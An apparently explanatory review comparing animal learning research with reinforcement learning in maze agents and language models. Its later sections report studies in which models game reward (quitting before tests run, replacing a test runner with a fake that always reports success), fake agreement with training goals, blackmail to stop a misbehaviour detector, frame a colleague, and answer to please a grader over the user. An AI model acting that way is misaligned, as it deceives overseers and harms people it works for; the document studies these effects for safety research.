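Jeong and colleagues concede that temporal-difference learning might fit their data if mice divide up time in a way nobody has yet described. Qian and colleagues offered a version of this defense in *Prospective contingency explains behavior and dopamine signals during associative learning* (2025). They gave mice extra rewards between trials. Licking and dopamine responses to the original cue fell if the extra rewards came without warning, but not if a different cue announced them. The original cue came before the same share of rewards either way, so a mouse that learns by looking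 back from rewards to cues should have lost confidence in it in both cases. A temporal-difference learner that also assigns value to the waiting period fits the results better, because unannounced rewards make waiting more valuable and the cue less of an improvement.

*Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning* replies that mice may treat the two cues as alike, so every cued reward would still seem to them to follow the same kind of cue. This could be right, but it makes the theory harder to test unless someone measures how similar the cues seem to the mice.

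### Fewer rewards, the same learning

A more recent finding from the same laboratory is difficult for both the Rescorla-Wagner rule and ordinary temporal-difference learning. Burke, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning*, taught mice that a brief tone meant sugar water, and varied only the time between trials:

| Time between trials | Average trials before mice licked at the tone |
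|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 176 |
| 60 seconds | 94 |
| 5 minutes | 17 |
| 10 minutes | 9 |
| 1 hour | 3.6 |

When rewards were up to ten minutes apart, the amount a mouse learned from each one was proportional to the time between them. Spacing rewards further apart meant fewer rewards in a given training time, but the mice learned proportionally more from each, so total learning depended only on how long they trained. Mice given a tenth as many rewards in the same time learned just as quickly. This rule failed when rewards were an hour apart, where it predicted learning after 1.3 trials.

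Mice whose trials were widely spaced needed fewer trials in total to learn. Having fewer trials a day doesn't explain this, because mice given only six trials a day, a minute apart, learned slowly. The time between tones doesn't explain it either, because when sugar followed only half the tones, mice needed about half as many rewards to learn.

The looking-back theory predicts this pattern, because a mouse that updates its memory only at rewards has to learn more from each one when they are rare. None of the standard temporal-difference models that Burke and colleagues tried reproduced it. The researchers could get an approximate fit by making the learning rate grow with the interval between rewards, but temporal-difference theory gives no reason why it should. Burke and colleagues suspect that skills do need repetition, so the result may not extend to them. The experiment also tested Pavlovian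 rather than operant learning, since the sugar came whether or not the mouse licked.

### A signal for how much to learn

In *Mesolimbic dopamine adapts the rate of learning from action*, Coddington, Lindo and Dudman (2023) studied how mice get better at collecting a reward. A tone sounded, and sweetened water arrived a second after it ended. They modeled the mice with an algorithm related to REINFORCE, in which the error depends on how quickly the mouse collects the water compared with what it expected. In their model, dopamine determines how much the mouse learns from the error, but not whether the error is positive or negative.

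This leads to the odd prediction that extra dopamine can weaken the behavior it follows. Suppose an attempt goes slightly worse than expected, with an error of −0.2. At a learning rate of 0.1, the tendency behind it changes by −0.02. If extra dopamine doubles the rate, the change is −0.04. If dopamine worked as a reward, it would strengthen the behavior instead.

A mouse that is already licking when the water arrives can hardly do better than expected, so its errors tend to be negative. Coddington and colleagues stimulated dopamine neurons in one group of mice only on trials when the mouse had licked early, and in another group only on trials when it had not. The stimulation roughly doubled the neurons' natural response to the water. The mice stimulated after early licking came to lick early less than the other group, whereas stamping in would have made them lick early more.

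Much stronger stimulation had the opposite effect and increased early licking. It also taught mice to release dopamine in response to a new cue, whereas stimulation the size of a natural reward did not. Natural dopamine bursts in this task last a fifth of a second or less, while Steinberg's laser pulses went on for one to three seconds. Some of the evidence that dopamine acts as a reward signal may therefore come from unnaturally large doses of stimulation. But the groups were small, with five and six mice in the main comparison and four in the test of strong stimulation after early licking.

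### The law of exercise returns

In *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal* (2025), Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues found a dopamine signal that strengthens a response through repetition, whatever its result, much as in Thorndike's largely abandoned law of exercise.

Their mice heard a burst of mostly high or mostly low tones and went to a port on the left or right for a reward. In the tail of the striatum, its rear end, dopamine rose when the mouse moved toward the side opposite the recorded hemisphere. It hardly responded to rewards, even when they were larger or smaller than expected. The signal shrank as the mice learned, and grew again when white noise replaced a familiar tone, although the movement was the same.

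Greenstreet and colleagues call this an action prediction error, the difference between the action the animal takes and how strongly that action was predicted. If a mouse goes left after a low sound 60 percent of the time, going left gives an error of 1 − 0.6, or 0.4. At 95 percent, the error is 0.05. Each error makes the mouse more likely to repeat the movement after the same sound.

Stimulating the release of this dopamine while the mice were making a choice gradually biased them toward that choice. Stimulation had no effect when it came with the outcome, and the mice didn't prefer a place where they received it. The stimulation seems to have strengthened a response without being a reward.

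In simulations, a learner with only this signal never mastered the task, because it kept repeating its random choices. Thorndike had made much the same argument against learning by repetition alone. But a learner with both this signal and a reward prediction error learned faster than one with only the reward prediction error. Reward first made the correct choice common, and repetition then entrenched it. Experiments in mice fit this account, because switching off neurons in the tail began to affect the animals' choices consistently only after they were getting about 65 percent right.

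This could explain why some well-practiced habits survive outcome devaluation. A connection built by repetition contains no record of the reward, so devaluing the reward does not weaken the connection. However, Greenstreet and colleagues did not test devaluation, and other researchers have found that dopamine in the same region responds to threats.

### Wanting and liking

Thorndike's idea of a satisfier combines "liking" and "wanting", which are separate in the brain according to the American neuroscientist Kent Berridge. "Liking" is the pleasure of a reward. "Wanting", also called incentive salience, is the pull of a reward or its cue, which need not involve conscious desire.

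Rats lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones, much as human babies do, and Berridge used these reactions to measure liking. Rats that had lost nearly all their dopamine would not eat, even if they starved, but they still licked their lips when someone put sugar in their mouths. Mice with unusually high dopamine worked harder for sugar without appearing to like it more. Dopamine therefore seems to matter much more for wanting a reward than for liking it.

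In *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation*, Berridge traces the theory to the psychologists Dalbir Bindra and Frederick Toates. Bindra proposed that a cue takes on some of the attraction of the reward it predicts. Toates added that the strength of this attraction depends on the animal's current bodily state, so a food cue attracts a hungry animal much more than a full one.

### The lever that meant salt

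In 2013 Mike Robinson and Berridge reported a test of this idea. A lever slid into a rat's cage, and then a tube squirted extremely salty water into its mouth. The rats learned to shrink away from the lever. They approached and nibbled another lever that signaled sugar.

Robinson and Berridge then used drugs to deplete the rats of sodium, a state the rats had never experienced. When the salt lever next appeared, the rats went straight to it and nibbled it as eagerly as they did the sugar lever. No salt came during this test, so they could not have learned from it that salt now tasted good.

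A stored record of past reward can't produce this change. Every earlier appearance of the salt lever had ended badly, so any average of those results is negative, whatever the learning rate. Temporal-difference learning could raise this value only after a better result, which the rat had not yet had. If bodily need merely amplified stored values, the lever's value would become more negative, as when −1 is tripled to −3. To approach the lever, the rat must have stored that it signaled the taste of salt, and valued that taste according to what its body now lacked.

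*A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* includes this step by recalculating how strongly a cue attracts the animal, given its current state, whenever the cue appears. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* gives a reinforcement learner a measure of how far its body is from balance, much as Juechems and Summerfield propose for human goals. In both cases, the modelers have to supply the need for sodium, because the models can't learn it from past reward.

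Salt may be a special case, because rats have evolved a specific hunger for sodium. In devaluation experiments, by contrast, rats usually have to taste a spoiled food again before they work less for it. But *Value-Driven Adaptations of Mesolimbic Dopamine Release* (Robke, Arbab and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar result with ordinary food. After rats had eaten their fill, a food cue triggered less dopamine right away, without any new pairing of the cue with the food.

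Dopamine's role in the appetite for salt is less clear. *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* reports that dopamine neurons respond to salt according to the animal's need for it. However, blocking dopamine receptors in the nucleus accumbens, the part of the striatum most often linked to wanting, did not change the appetite for salt.

### Which behavior the law describes

The brain evidence supports response strengthening most clearly for practiced responses to familiar cues, such as the choices of Greenstreet's mice. Even in these cases, part of the strengthening comes from a signal that does not depend on reward, so reward matters mainly because it determines which responses the animal repeats.

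The evidence is weaker for responses that an animal is still learning. A burst of dopamine can strengthen recently active connections, but in Coddington's mice, natural amounts didn't always strengthen the preceding act. Most of the other experiments can't answer this question because they measured how animals react to cues, not whether reward strengthened a particular act.

The law of effect does not explain why a rat approaches a cue for something its body has just begun to need. The rat has learned from experience what the cue leads to, but whether it wants that outcome depends on its present need.

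## Experiments on game-playing and maze-solving networks

Researchers who train a small neural network have a complete record of its rewards, because they write the program that gives them, and they can repeat the training from scratch with one detail changed. Neither is possible with a rat. Researchers can also read or overwrite any number inside the trained network, and they can switch learning off before a test, so that a missing reward doesn't change the network and its behavior reflects only its earlier training.

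### A coin at the end of the level

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on a video game in which a character starts on the left, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns its only reward, worth 10, by reaching a coin. The agent trained for 200 million steps on 100,000 levels, always with the coin at the far right, next to a wall. When they then moved the coin to random places, the agent still avoided the obstacles skillfully, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. They call this goal misgeneralization, because the agent stays competent in a new situation but pursues the wrong goal.

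The agent still picked up many coins that happened to lie in its way. In a later replication, *CoinRun* (2023), the agent got the coin in 59.13 percent of levels, compared with 55.50 percent for a baseline agent. The coin itself therefore seems to have had little or no attraction for the agent.

During training, the coin and the end of the level always appeared together, like the bins and the color blue in the trash robot's building, so the reward did not favor the coin over the end of the level. Something else must have determined which goal the network learned, perhaps how easily it could learn each one from the pixels on the screen. In another experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow line in a maze, then let it choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It went to the gem 89 percent of the time, although the reward had never favored color over shape.

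Thorndike's law of effect could explain the agent's behavior in the coin game without reference to goals, since reward might have strengthened moving right. When Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable, the agent ran straight through it all 114 times it got there. The critic, the part of the system that estimates future reward, gave the highest value to positions just before the wall, whether or not a coin was there. The same rewards had given the wall a high learned value, much like a conditioned reinforcer, but they had not made the agent stop there.

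A maze provides better evidence of a learned goal. An agent trained with the cheese always in the upper right corner later went to that corner even if the cheese was elsewhere. The walls differed from maze to maze, so no fixed series of moves led to the corner. The agent had to use different movements to reach the same place, which is closer to what we would expect of an acquired want.

Another maze contained keys and chests. The agent earned a reward only for opening chests, and opening each one used up a key. During training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth collecting. Langosco and colleagues then gave the agent twice as many keys as chests. It went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, though it could use only half of them. Sometimes it tried to reach the pictures of keys it already held, which the game displays in a corner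 of the screen.

Wolfe's chimpanzee Moos did little work for chips when he already had plenty, but this agent kept collecting keys it could not use. However, it had never had surplus keys during training, and with its learning switched off it could not learn that the extra ones were useless.

### How much variety is enough

Langosco and colleagues greatly reduced the problem in the coin game by placing the coin randomly in 2 percent of the training levels. Another replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), found that spreading the coins over the rightmost fifth of the level was enough for the agent to seek them anywhere.

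A little variety doesn't always work, though. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, trained agents in mazes where the cheese was usually in one corner. With standard training, agents learned to seek the corner unless the cheese was somewhere else in at least about 10 percent of the levels. When the misleading cue was a dish that usually lay with the cheese, separating the two in about 1 percent of the levels was enough.

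Rare exceptions have little effect on training because they barely change the average score. Suppose the best possible score in every maze is 1, and an agent that always goes to the corner scores 1 when the cheese is there and 0 when it isn't. If the cheese is elsewhere in 1 percent of the mazes, the agent averages 0.99. Training that ends within 0.01 of the best possible average could therefore produce an agent that ignores the cheese.

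Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried to fix this by choosing training levels according to the agent's regret:

regret = best possible score − agent's score

The corner-seeking agent has a regret of 0 when the cheese is in the corner and 1 when it is elsewhere. A program that selects mazes with high regret will therefore keep giving the agent the rare mazes in which going to the corner fails. Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved that if this process comes close enough to its ideal, the agent will perform nearly as well as possible on the intended goal in any mixture of the available levels.

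In practice, all the regret-based methods taught agents to seek the cheese when only 1 percent of the mazes had it outside the corner. The best method worked even when such mazes made up 0.001 percent, but it relied on a program that calculated the best possible score in each maze. A version that estimated that score from the agent's best attempts did worse than standard training in the maze with keys and chests, because the agent rarely achieved a high score there by chance. The approach also requires levels in which the two goals call for different behavior, and a correct reward in those levels.

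### Signals inside a maze network

Langosco and colleagues trained 15 maze networks, each with the cheese confined to a different-sized region in the upper right. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023), Mini, Grietzer and colleagues focused on one that had always found the cheese within a five-by-five square during training. They ran this network, which had 3.5 million adjustable numbers, in about 5,000 new mazes where it had to choose between a path to the cheese and a path to the upper-right corner.

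The network got to the cheese in 71.4 percent of these mazes, so it had not simply learned to prefer the corner. Its choices depended on the layout, and a statistical model using three distances in the maze predicted them correctly 82.4 percent of the time. The network was more likely to go to cheese that was close in a straight line, even after allowing for the number of steps needed to reach it. It seems to have learned two goals and pursued one or the other depending on the circumstances, as shard theory would predict.

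Mini and colleagues then examined 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid of numbers, about halfway through the network's calculations. In 11 of them, the high numbers appeared where the cheese was. To test whether these 11 channels affected the network's choices, the researchers replaced their contents with those from another maze. If the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, the network's preferred move at the fork changed in 40 percent of 200 mazes. If the cheese was in the same place in both, the move changed in only 11 percent.

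The researchers could also redirect the agent by setting just one of the 32,768 numbers in these 128 channels to a high value. This often sent the agent past the real cheese to the corresponding part of the maze, though it did not work for every location. Moving the cheese itself redirected the agent more reliably, so the network probably had other ways of tracking the cheese that the researchers had not found.

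Changing the channels changes where the agent goes, which is strong evidence that they help guide it. It is weaker evidence that they contain a goal, because they might only represent where the cheese is. Misleading an animal about the location of food would also redirect it without changing what it wanted. In another test, Mini and colleagues calculated how the presence of cheese changed the network's activity and subtracted that difference. The agent then often behaved as if it had not seen cheese. If adding the difference had strengthened a want, we might expect the agent to seek cheese more, but it did not.

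### Tolman's test on a network

Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues (2025), in *Latent learning*, tested networks for the kind of latent learning that Tolman had found in rats. They trained an agent in 3,072 mazes, each with 20 objects, and rewarded it for finding 15 of them when told to. The agent often passed the other five but was never told to find them in that maze. The researchers then tested whether it could go to one of those five when asked.

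The agent did much worse with these objects than with those it had practiced finding, and some of its successes came from searching the maze. Inattention doesn't easily explain the poorer performance, because training also required the network to reconstruct what it saw.

Lampinen and colleagues found the same problem without any reward, in networks trained to predict text. In one experiment, a network learned thousands of codes, each of which replaced 40 symbols with others. It could recite a whole code from memory, and it could encode a message when the code was in front of it. But for some symbols in some codes, it had seen the definition without practicing the encoding, and it almost always failed to encode these symbols from memory.

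To try to remedy this, they gave the network a record of a relevant earlier experience, usually mixed with a few irrelevant ones. This largely solved the problem with the codes. In the mazes it helped significantly, but the agent still did far better with objects it had practiced finding. Records of irrelevant experiences did not help in a control experiment with text.

The network also had to learn how to use such records. In training, the maze agent usually had five goals in a row in the same maze, so it could practice using what it had just seen. When Lampinen and colleagues gave it only one goal at a time, it failed the test even with the right records. It also did badly when they trained it on 100 mazes instead of 3,072.

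A network that relies only on its trained weights therefore resembles Thorndike's animals more than Tolman's. If the right memory is included in its input, it can use information that it encountered before it needed it, but the experimenters had to choose that memory, and Tolman's rats had no such help. Lampinen and colleagues also point out that networks sometimes infer facts they never practiced, especially when associations between similar things suggest the answer.

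### Making a goal less valuable

*The LoCA Regret* (2020) introduced a test for reinforcement learners that resembles outcome devaluation, and *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (Wan, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues, 2022) improved it. The agent first learns that one goal gives a reward of 4 and another gives 2. The first goal's reward then falls to 1, and the agent continues training while confined to a small area around that goal. Finally, the researchers switch learning off and start the agent from places all over the environment. An agent that has adapted to the change should head for the second goal from nearly everywhere.

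The small area has the same purpose as removing the lever in the rat experiments. It lets the agent learn that the goal has lost value without retracing the routes that used to lead there.

Wan and colleagues tested PlaNet and DreamerV2, two deep learning systems that learn a model of their environment, on a simulated arm with two joints. Neither system redirected the arm properly. An earlier study had found a similar failure in MuZero, which plans with a learned model.

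This resembles habit, but it happened because PlaNet and DreamerV2 learn repeatedly from stored records of past experience, and the old records still contained a reward of 4. When Wan and colleagues deleted those records, the systems learned the new reward but forgot the rewards elsewhere. The systems failed because their models of the environment were wrong, whereas Adams's overtrained rats apparently pressed the lever without using any such model. *Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes* (2023) proposes deleting old records only for the area the agent has just revisited.

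Sarsa, a simpler learner without a model, did behave like an animal with a habit and kept heading for the goal that now gave a reward of 1. Wan and colleagues also tested a modified version of linear Dyna, a simple model-based program, which adapted almost perfectly. A neural-network version adapted poorly because it also forgot.

Passing the test would not prove that an agent plans. *Predictive representations* (2024) discusses learners that store which places they expect to visit separately from the reward in each place. They calculate the value of an action as:

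value = sum over places of (expected visits × reward there)

In the earlier maze, turning left usually ends at the box worth 4 and turning right usually ends at the box worth 3. If the first box's reward falls to 1, the value of turning left immediately becomes 1, and the learner turns right without having to imagine a route one step at a time. *Deep Successor Reinforcement Learning* (2016) showed that a deep network of this kind could quickly adjust its estimates when a goal's reward rose from 1 to 3, but it did not test whether the agent would abandon a goal.

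A network may also learn to plan even if its training algorithm contains no model of the environment. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports planning in a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle game about pushing boxes. The researchers used linear probes, simple classifiers trained to detect a concept in a network's internal activity. So we can't tell from the type of training algorithm alone whether an agent has learned habits or plans.

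### Agents with earlier knowledge

The game and maze agents started with random weights, and their worlds contained only a few things to pursue. Their preference for a corner or a color may be weak evidence about a system that has already learned what coins and instructions are.

Language models get this kind of knowledge from the text they are trained on. *Unrewarded Exploration in Large Language Models Reveals Latent Learning from Psychology* (2026) reports that language models improved by exploring without reward, and improved further once reward began. This differs from Lampinen's result, but the two studies tested different abilities and different networks.

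Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents*, ran a test that resembles devaluation but changes the instruction instead of the reward. On a shopping page, for example, the original task might call for a blue product and the new one for a red product. The researchers measured how often a small language model, Qwen3-4B, still chose the old action. They trained one copy with reward for 200 updates and another to imitate recorded actions for 800:

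| Type of task | Before training | After reward | After imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household chores | 1.4% | 12.6% | 21.1% |
| Science experiments | 0.5% | 2.6% | 10.2% |
| Shopping | 10.0% | 34.8% | 8.6% |

After training with reward, the model repeated the old action more often in all three settings, though it usually did something else. Imitation without any reward had a similar effect in two of them, so practice alone may explain part of the change, as Thorndike's law of exercise would suggest. The amounts of training differed too much for a fair comparison between reward and imitation.

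An experiment closer to those done with rats would keep the instruction the same and change the value of the outcome. *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (2026) proposes training an agent through the consequences of its actions, then either setting the outcome's reward to zero in a separate phase or telling the agent that the outcome is now worthless. The second method requires an agent that understands what it is told, and would test whether that understanding can override what the agent learned from reward.

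## Studies of language models trained with reward

A rat in a lever experiment starts with inherited biases and little experience, and a maze network starts with random weights. A language model, by contrast, has learned to predict a vast body of text before it receives any reward. During this stage, called pretraining, it learns a good deal of mathematics and programming and encounters many descriptions of how people behave, including people who cheat on tests. Reward therefore acts on a system that can already do many things and has information about what those things mean.

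Developers often reward models on tasks that a program can check, such as mathematics problems. In a common method called GRPO, the model writes several answers to the same question, and the program gives each one a reward of 1 or 0. The algorithm then scores each answer against the rest of its group:

score = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

If two of eight answers are correct, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each correct answer scores 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58, so training makes the correct answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely. This is close to REINFORCE with the group's average as the baseline.

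### Rewards that carry no information

If a coin toss decides each reward, correct and wrong answers both score zero on average, so the law of effect gives no reason to expect improvement. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, tried this and several other poor rewards on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Before this training, the model solved 49.4 percent of MATH-500, a standard set of 500 problems. Every kind of reward improved its score:

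| What earned the reward | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The model's own most common answer | 27.1 |
| A wrong answer that the model often gave | 24.1 |
| A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Any answer inside the requested box | 13.8 |

General-purpose Qwen models also improved when only wrong answers earned rewards. Meta's Llama models and the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo models mostly stayed the same or got worse when a coin toss decided the rewards or only wrong answers earned them.

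Shao and colleagues traced part of the difference to Qwen2.5-Math's existing tendency to work through problems by writing Python code, which it had no way of running. It got 60.9 percent of its answers with code right, compared with 28.0 percent of the others. Training with the poor rewards raised the share of answers containing code from 65 percent to about 90 percent or more. However, this shift can't explain the whole gain. If the accuracy of each kind of answer had stayed the same, using code 90 percent of the time would give a score of 0.9 × 60.9 + 0.1 × 28.0, or about 58 percent. The score would then have risen by 8 points rather than the actual 21.

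In a later version of the paper, Shao and colleagues attributed the improvement from random rewards to a detail of GRPO called clipping, which limits how much one update can raise the probability of a word. The limit is proportional to the word's current probability. With a limit of 20 percent, a probability of 0.5 can rise to 0.6, but a probability of 0.01 can rise only to 0.012. Random rewards could therefore favor whatever the model already tends to write. If so, something like Thorndike's law of exercise explains the improvement better than his law of effect does.

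Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, calculated that this bias is too small to teach the model anything useful. In their experiments, clipping made answers less varied, but the loss of variety didn't by itself improve accuracy. They also found gains from random rewards in a Llama model and in QwQ, another model from Qwen's developers. They suggested that random rewards do less harm to strong models because those models write fewer wrong answers that could be rewarded by chance.

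The test problems may also have been in Qwen's training data. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, gave models the first 60 percent of each MATH-500 problem and asked them to continue. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest of the problem exactly 54.6 percent of the time, compared with 3.8 percent for a Llama model. Neither model could do this for any problem in a newer set. Wu and colleagues then trained the Qwen model on freshly generated arithmetic. Rewarding correct answers steadily improved its performance, random rewards made training unstable without reliable gains, and rewarding wrong answers quickly made its performance worse.

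*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) argues that certain layers of the network switch Qwen from reasoning to memorized answers. But it counts any question that the model got wrong before training and right afterwards as memorized, which assumes part of what it sets out to show.

Memorized answers can't be the full explanation. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) used newly generated arithmetic problems and saved copies of an OLMo model, one from the end of pretraining and another from shortly afterwards, when its developers had switched to more carefully chosen text. They trained both copies on the same answers with the same coin-toss rewards, and repeated this 16 times for each set of answers. When the later copy had written the answers, it gained 13.7 percentage points on average and the earlier copy gained 2.9. When the earlier copy had written them, the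 gains were 4.5 and 0.6. Chen's explanation can't account for the difference between the copies, because both were trained with the same wrong answers rewarded by chance.

A further experiment replaced the mathematics questions with random strings. When the prompt still told the model to solve a math problem, the best of 32 runs raised its score on real problems from 20.5 to 68.5 percent. Without that instruction, no run got above 23 percent. The instruction apparently brought out ways of working that random rewards could then strengthen by chance.

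These gains were unreliable. Across twelve copies from the later stage of training, the average effect of random rewards ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to a gain of 26.8, and the largest gain occurred only because four of the eight runs did extremely well. This looks like the drift in Pólya's urn, where early luck decides the result, except that here pretraining had already given the model something useful that a lucky run could draw on. When applied to copies from the end of pretraining, correct rewards raised the score by 79.5 points on average, while random ones raised it by 4.3. Neither helped copies from very early in pretraining.

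*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this research, describes the cause as unsettled because the studies used different models, prompts and clipping. In each explanation, though, the effect of a reward depends heavily on what the model has already learned.

### Pretraining and innate bias

Pretraining resembles an innate constraint in that it affects what a model readily learns from reward. Garcia's rats readily connected sickness with taste but not with light. Similarly, a Qwen model readily learns some things from reward that a Llama model doesn't. *Checking the Checkers* reports that, unlike Qwen models of similar size, a Llama model resisted learning to cheat for reward even after researchers had primed it to cheat.

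The comparison with instinctive drift fails in several ways. The Brelands' animals lost food because of their biases, whereas Qwen's tendency to use code raised its score. Evolution also favored biases that helped animals survive and reproduce, while pretraining only rewards a network, loosely speaking, for predicting text. Researchers can also change pretraining quickly. The two copies that Mao and colleagues compared had both been trained on nearly 3,900 billion tokens, or pieces of words, and one had been trained on 5 billion more, an increase of only about 0.1 percent.

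The most important difference is that pretraining supplies descriptions of behavior as well as tendencies to behave. A raccoon inherits a way of handling food, but it doesn't inherit the idea that rubbing coins is wrong. A language model can learn from its training text that people regard some acts as cheating, and that people who cheat may do other bad things. Rewarding such an act could therefore affect the model's other behavior too.

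### Cheating that spreads

Reward hacking means getting a high score in a way the designers did not intend. For example, a checker may accept any program that finishes without an error, so a model can earn the reward by making its program quit before the tests run. If reward only strengthens responses, a model that learns this trick should become more likely to quit early in similar programming tasks, but there would be no reason to expect it to become more willing to blackmail someone.

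In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, reported that a model that had learned to hack its reward also misbehaved in unrelated tests. They had told the model about possible hacks, either in its prompt or in documents added to its earlier training, and then rewarded it on programming tasks where the hacks worked. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) lists the misbehavior as faking agreement with its training goals, cooperating with malicious aims, and acts resembling sabotage. Anthropic used its own models and training tasks, so outsiders could not repeat the experiment exactly.

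Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, built an open version with Llama-3.3-70B and 103 programming problems. They made the tests incorrect so that honest solutions would tend to fail, and told the model about two ways to cheat. They measured its wider behavior in conversations with an automated auditor and in two fictional office scenarios. In one, the model could use blackmail to stop the installation of a system that would detect its misbehavior. In the other, it could frame a human colleague for breaking the law, which would lead the firm to give the AI a bigger role.

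The models that learned to hack scored between 0.25 and 0.36 on a combined measure of misbehavior. Their scores rose as they learned to hack, while the scores of models that never learned to hack did not. When Jose and Stastny added the line "Reward hacking is considered aligned behavior in this case" to the training prompt, the models still learned to hack but behaved about as well elsewhere as models that had never hacked.

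Only the description of the rewarded act differed between the two cases, which is good evidence that rewarding an act doesn't by itself determine what else a model learns from it.

### Asking for the unwanted behavior

Researchers call this technique inoculation prompting. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, tested it by training models to imitate examples, without reward. In one experiment, they trained a small Qwen model only on programs that passed the visible test by containing its answer and would fail other tests. They added an instruction to write such programs, then removed it after training. The model wrote more correct programs and cheated less than one trained on the same examples without the instruction. With two of the four instructions they tried, it even did better than before training.

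The technique also worked with a false pattern in restaurant reviews. In the training examples, every review that mentioned ambiance had a high rating. A model told during training to rate such reviews higher relied less on the pattern when the instruction was removed. An irrelevant instruction, such as one about shoe size, was much less effective.

Blocking may explain this. In the puzzle-box example, the preference for a response grew by 1 minus its probability. If a prompt makes cheating 90 percent likely, an example of cheating adds 0.1 to the preference for cheating, compared with 0.9 if cheating were 10 percent likely. With the instruction, the model has little left to learn from the example, much as a rat learns little about a new light presented with a familiar tone.

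Some results fit this explanation. In four comparisons, instructions that brought out more of the unwanted behavior before training tended to work better as inoculations, with correlations from 0.57 to 0.90. But the instructions protected the small Qwen model even though none of them made it cheat before training. Wichers and colleagues think the model had not yet learned to follow instructions, so it may have learned to connect the instruction with cheating during training.

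The wording matters a great deal. With a model that learned to agree too readily with users, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked much better than the same sentence beginning with "Respond". In a separate paper with the same main title, Tan and colleagues (2025) studied models that behave badly in general after training on insecure computer code. Mentioning "malice" in the training prompt almost completely prevented this, while mentioning "evil" worked less well. Telling an inoculated model "You write secure code" brought back some of the bad behavior. Inoculation therefore seems to limit a tendency to certain circumstances more than it removes it.

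A model that calls reward hacking acceptable can still misbehave after reward training. Jose and Stastny trained a model on about 56,000 invented documents that presented reward hacking as a helpful way to find flaws in tests. The model then defended hacking even when challenged, and approved of its own hacks. After reward training, however, it misbehaved more than the models that had not read the documents, with scores between 0.37 and 0.55. When other documents linked hacking to particular ethical opinions, models that learned to hack adopted those opinions. Jose and Stastny conclude that such documents can create a new association more easily than override an old one.

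### Hacking that does not spread

Learning to hack does not reliably lead to other misbehavior. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, repeated Anthropic's design at the UK AI Security Institute with two OLMo models and two open models from OpenAI. When the prompt described the hacks, all four models learned to use them in most conditions, but the average rate of misbehavior in the worst of these runs was only 4.0 to 6.4 percent, and the largest model hardly changed. When documents described the hacks instead, the average rate reached 12.8 percent, mostly because one model framed its colleague 65 percent of the time. Jose and Stastny note that inoculation brought no measurable benefit in these experiments.

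In *Reward hacking without egregious misalignment*, Yudelson and Ivanov (2026) rewarded OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120b and the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 on a wide range of programming tasks with flaws. The models received no documents or hints about hacks and had to find the flaws themselves. GPT-OSS often wrote "let's cheat" before cheating. When the researchers made the tests hard to tamper with, it replaced the program that ran them with a fake one that always reported success. After training, both models also hacked more in new tasks, but their scores on Anthropic's six tests of wider misbehavior stayed about the same, close to zero.

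Yudelson and Ivanov tried to produce the wider misbehavior by telling a model during training that hacking was completely unacceptable and a clear sign of a broken, misaligned AI. The model hacked less for a while and then resumed, but its behavior elsewhere barely changed. It must therefore take more than describing hacking as bad to cause the wider misbehavior, at least in these models. Both models can still become broadly misaligned when trained to imitate bad examples.

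Hints and documents may encourage a model to treat many separate tricks as a single trait called "reward hacking", which it already associates with bad character. A model that discovers the tricks for itself might learn them separately. Yudelson and Ivanov's training may also have been too weak or too narrow to show a wider effect. Published results could also be unrepresentative. One reader commented on the post that several earlier attempts to get broad misalignment from reward had failed, and that nobody had published them.

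### Do models come to seek reward?

A model can hack without seeking reward. It may have learned to skip difficult tests without representing anything about how its work is scored. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call a model reward-seeking to the extent that it acts on its beliefs about what its grader rewards, where the grader is whatever process scores its work.

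Models sometimes write about graders. In March 2026, OpenAI reported that o3 and newer models reasoned increasingly about scoring and oversight during reward training meant to improve their abilities. In one example from Højmark and colleagues, a user asked a version of o3 from late in training for an odd number, but stray data in the prompt suggested that a grader wanted an even one. The model reasoned that it should please the grader and answered 4.

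Højmark and colleagues cite other reports of such reasoning, including an evaluation of GPT-5.6 by METR, an independent evaluator. They also cite Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.8, in which a monitor of the model's internal activity detected awareness of a grader in about 5 percent of sampled training episodes. Awareness is weaker evidence than pursuit, however, since a model could notice a grader and ignore it.

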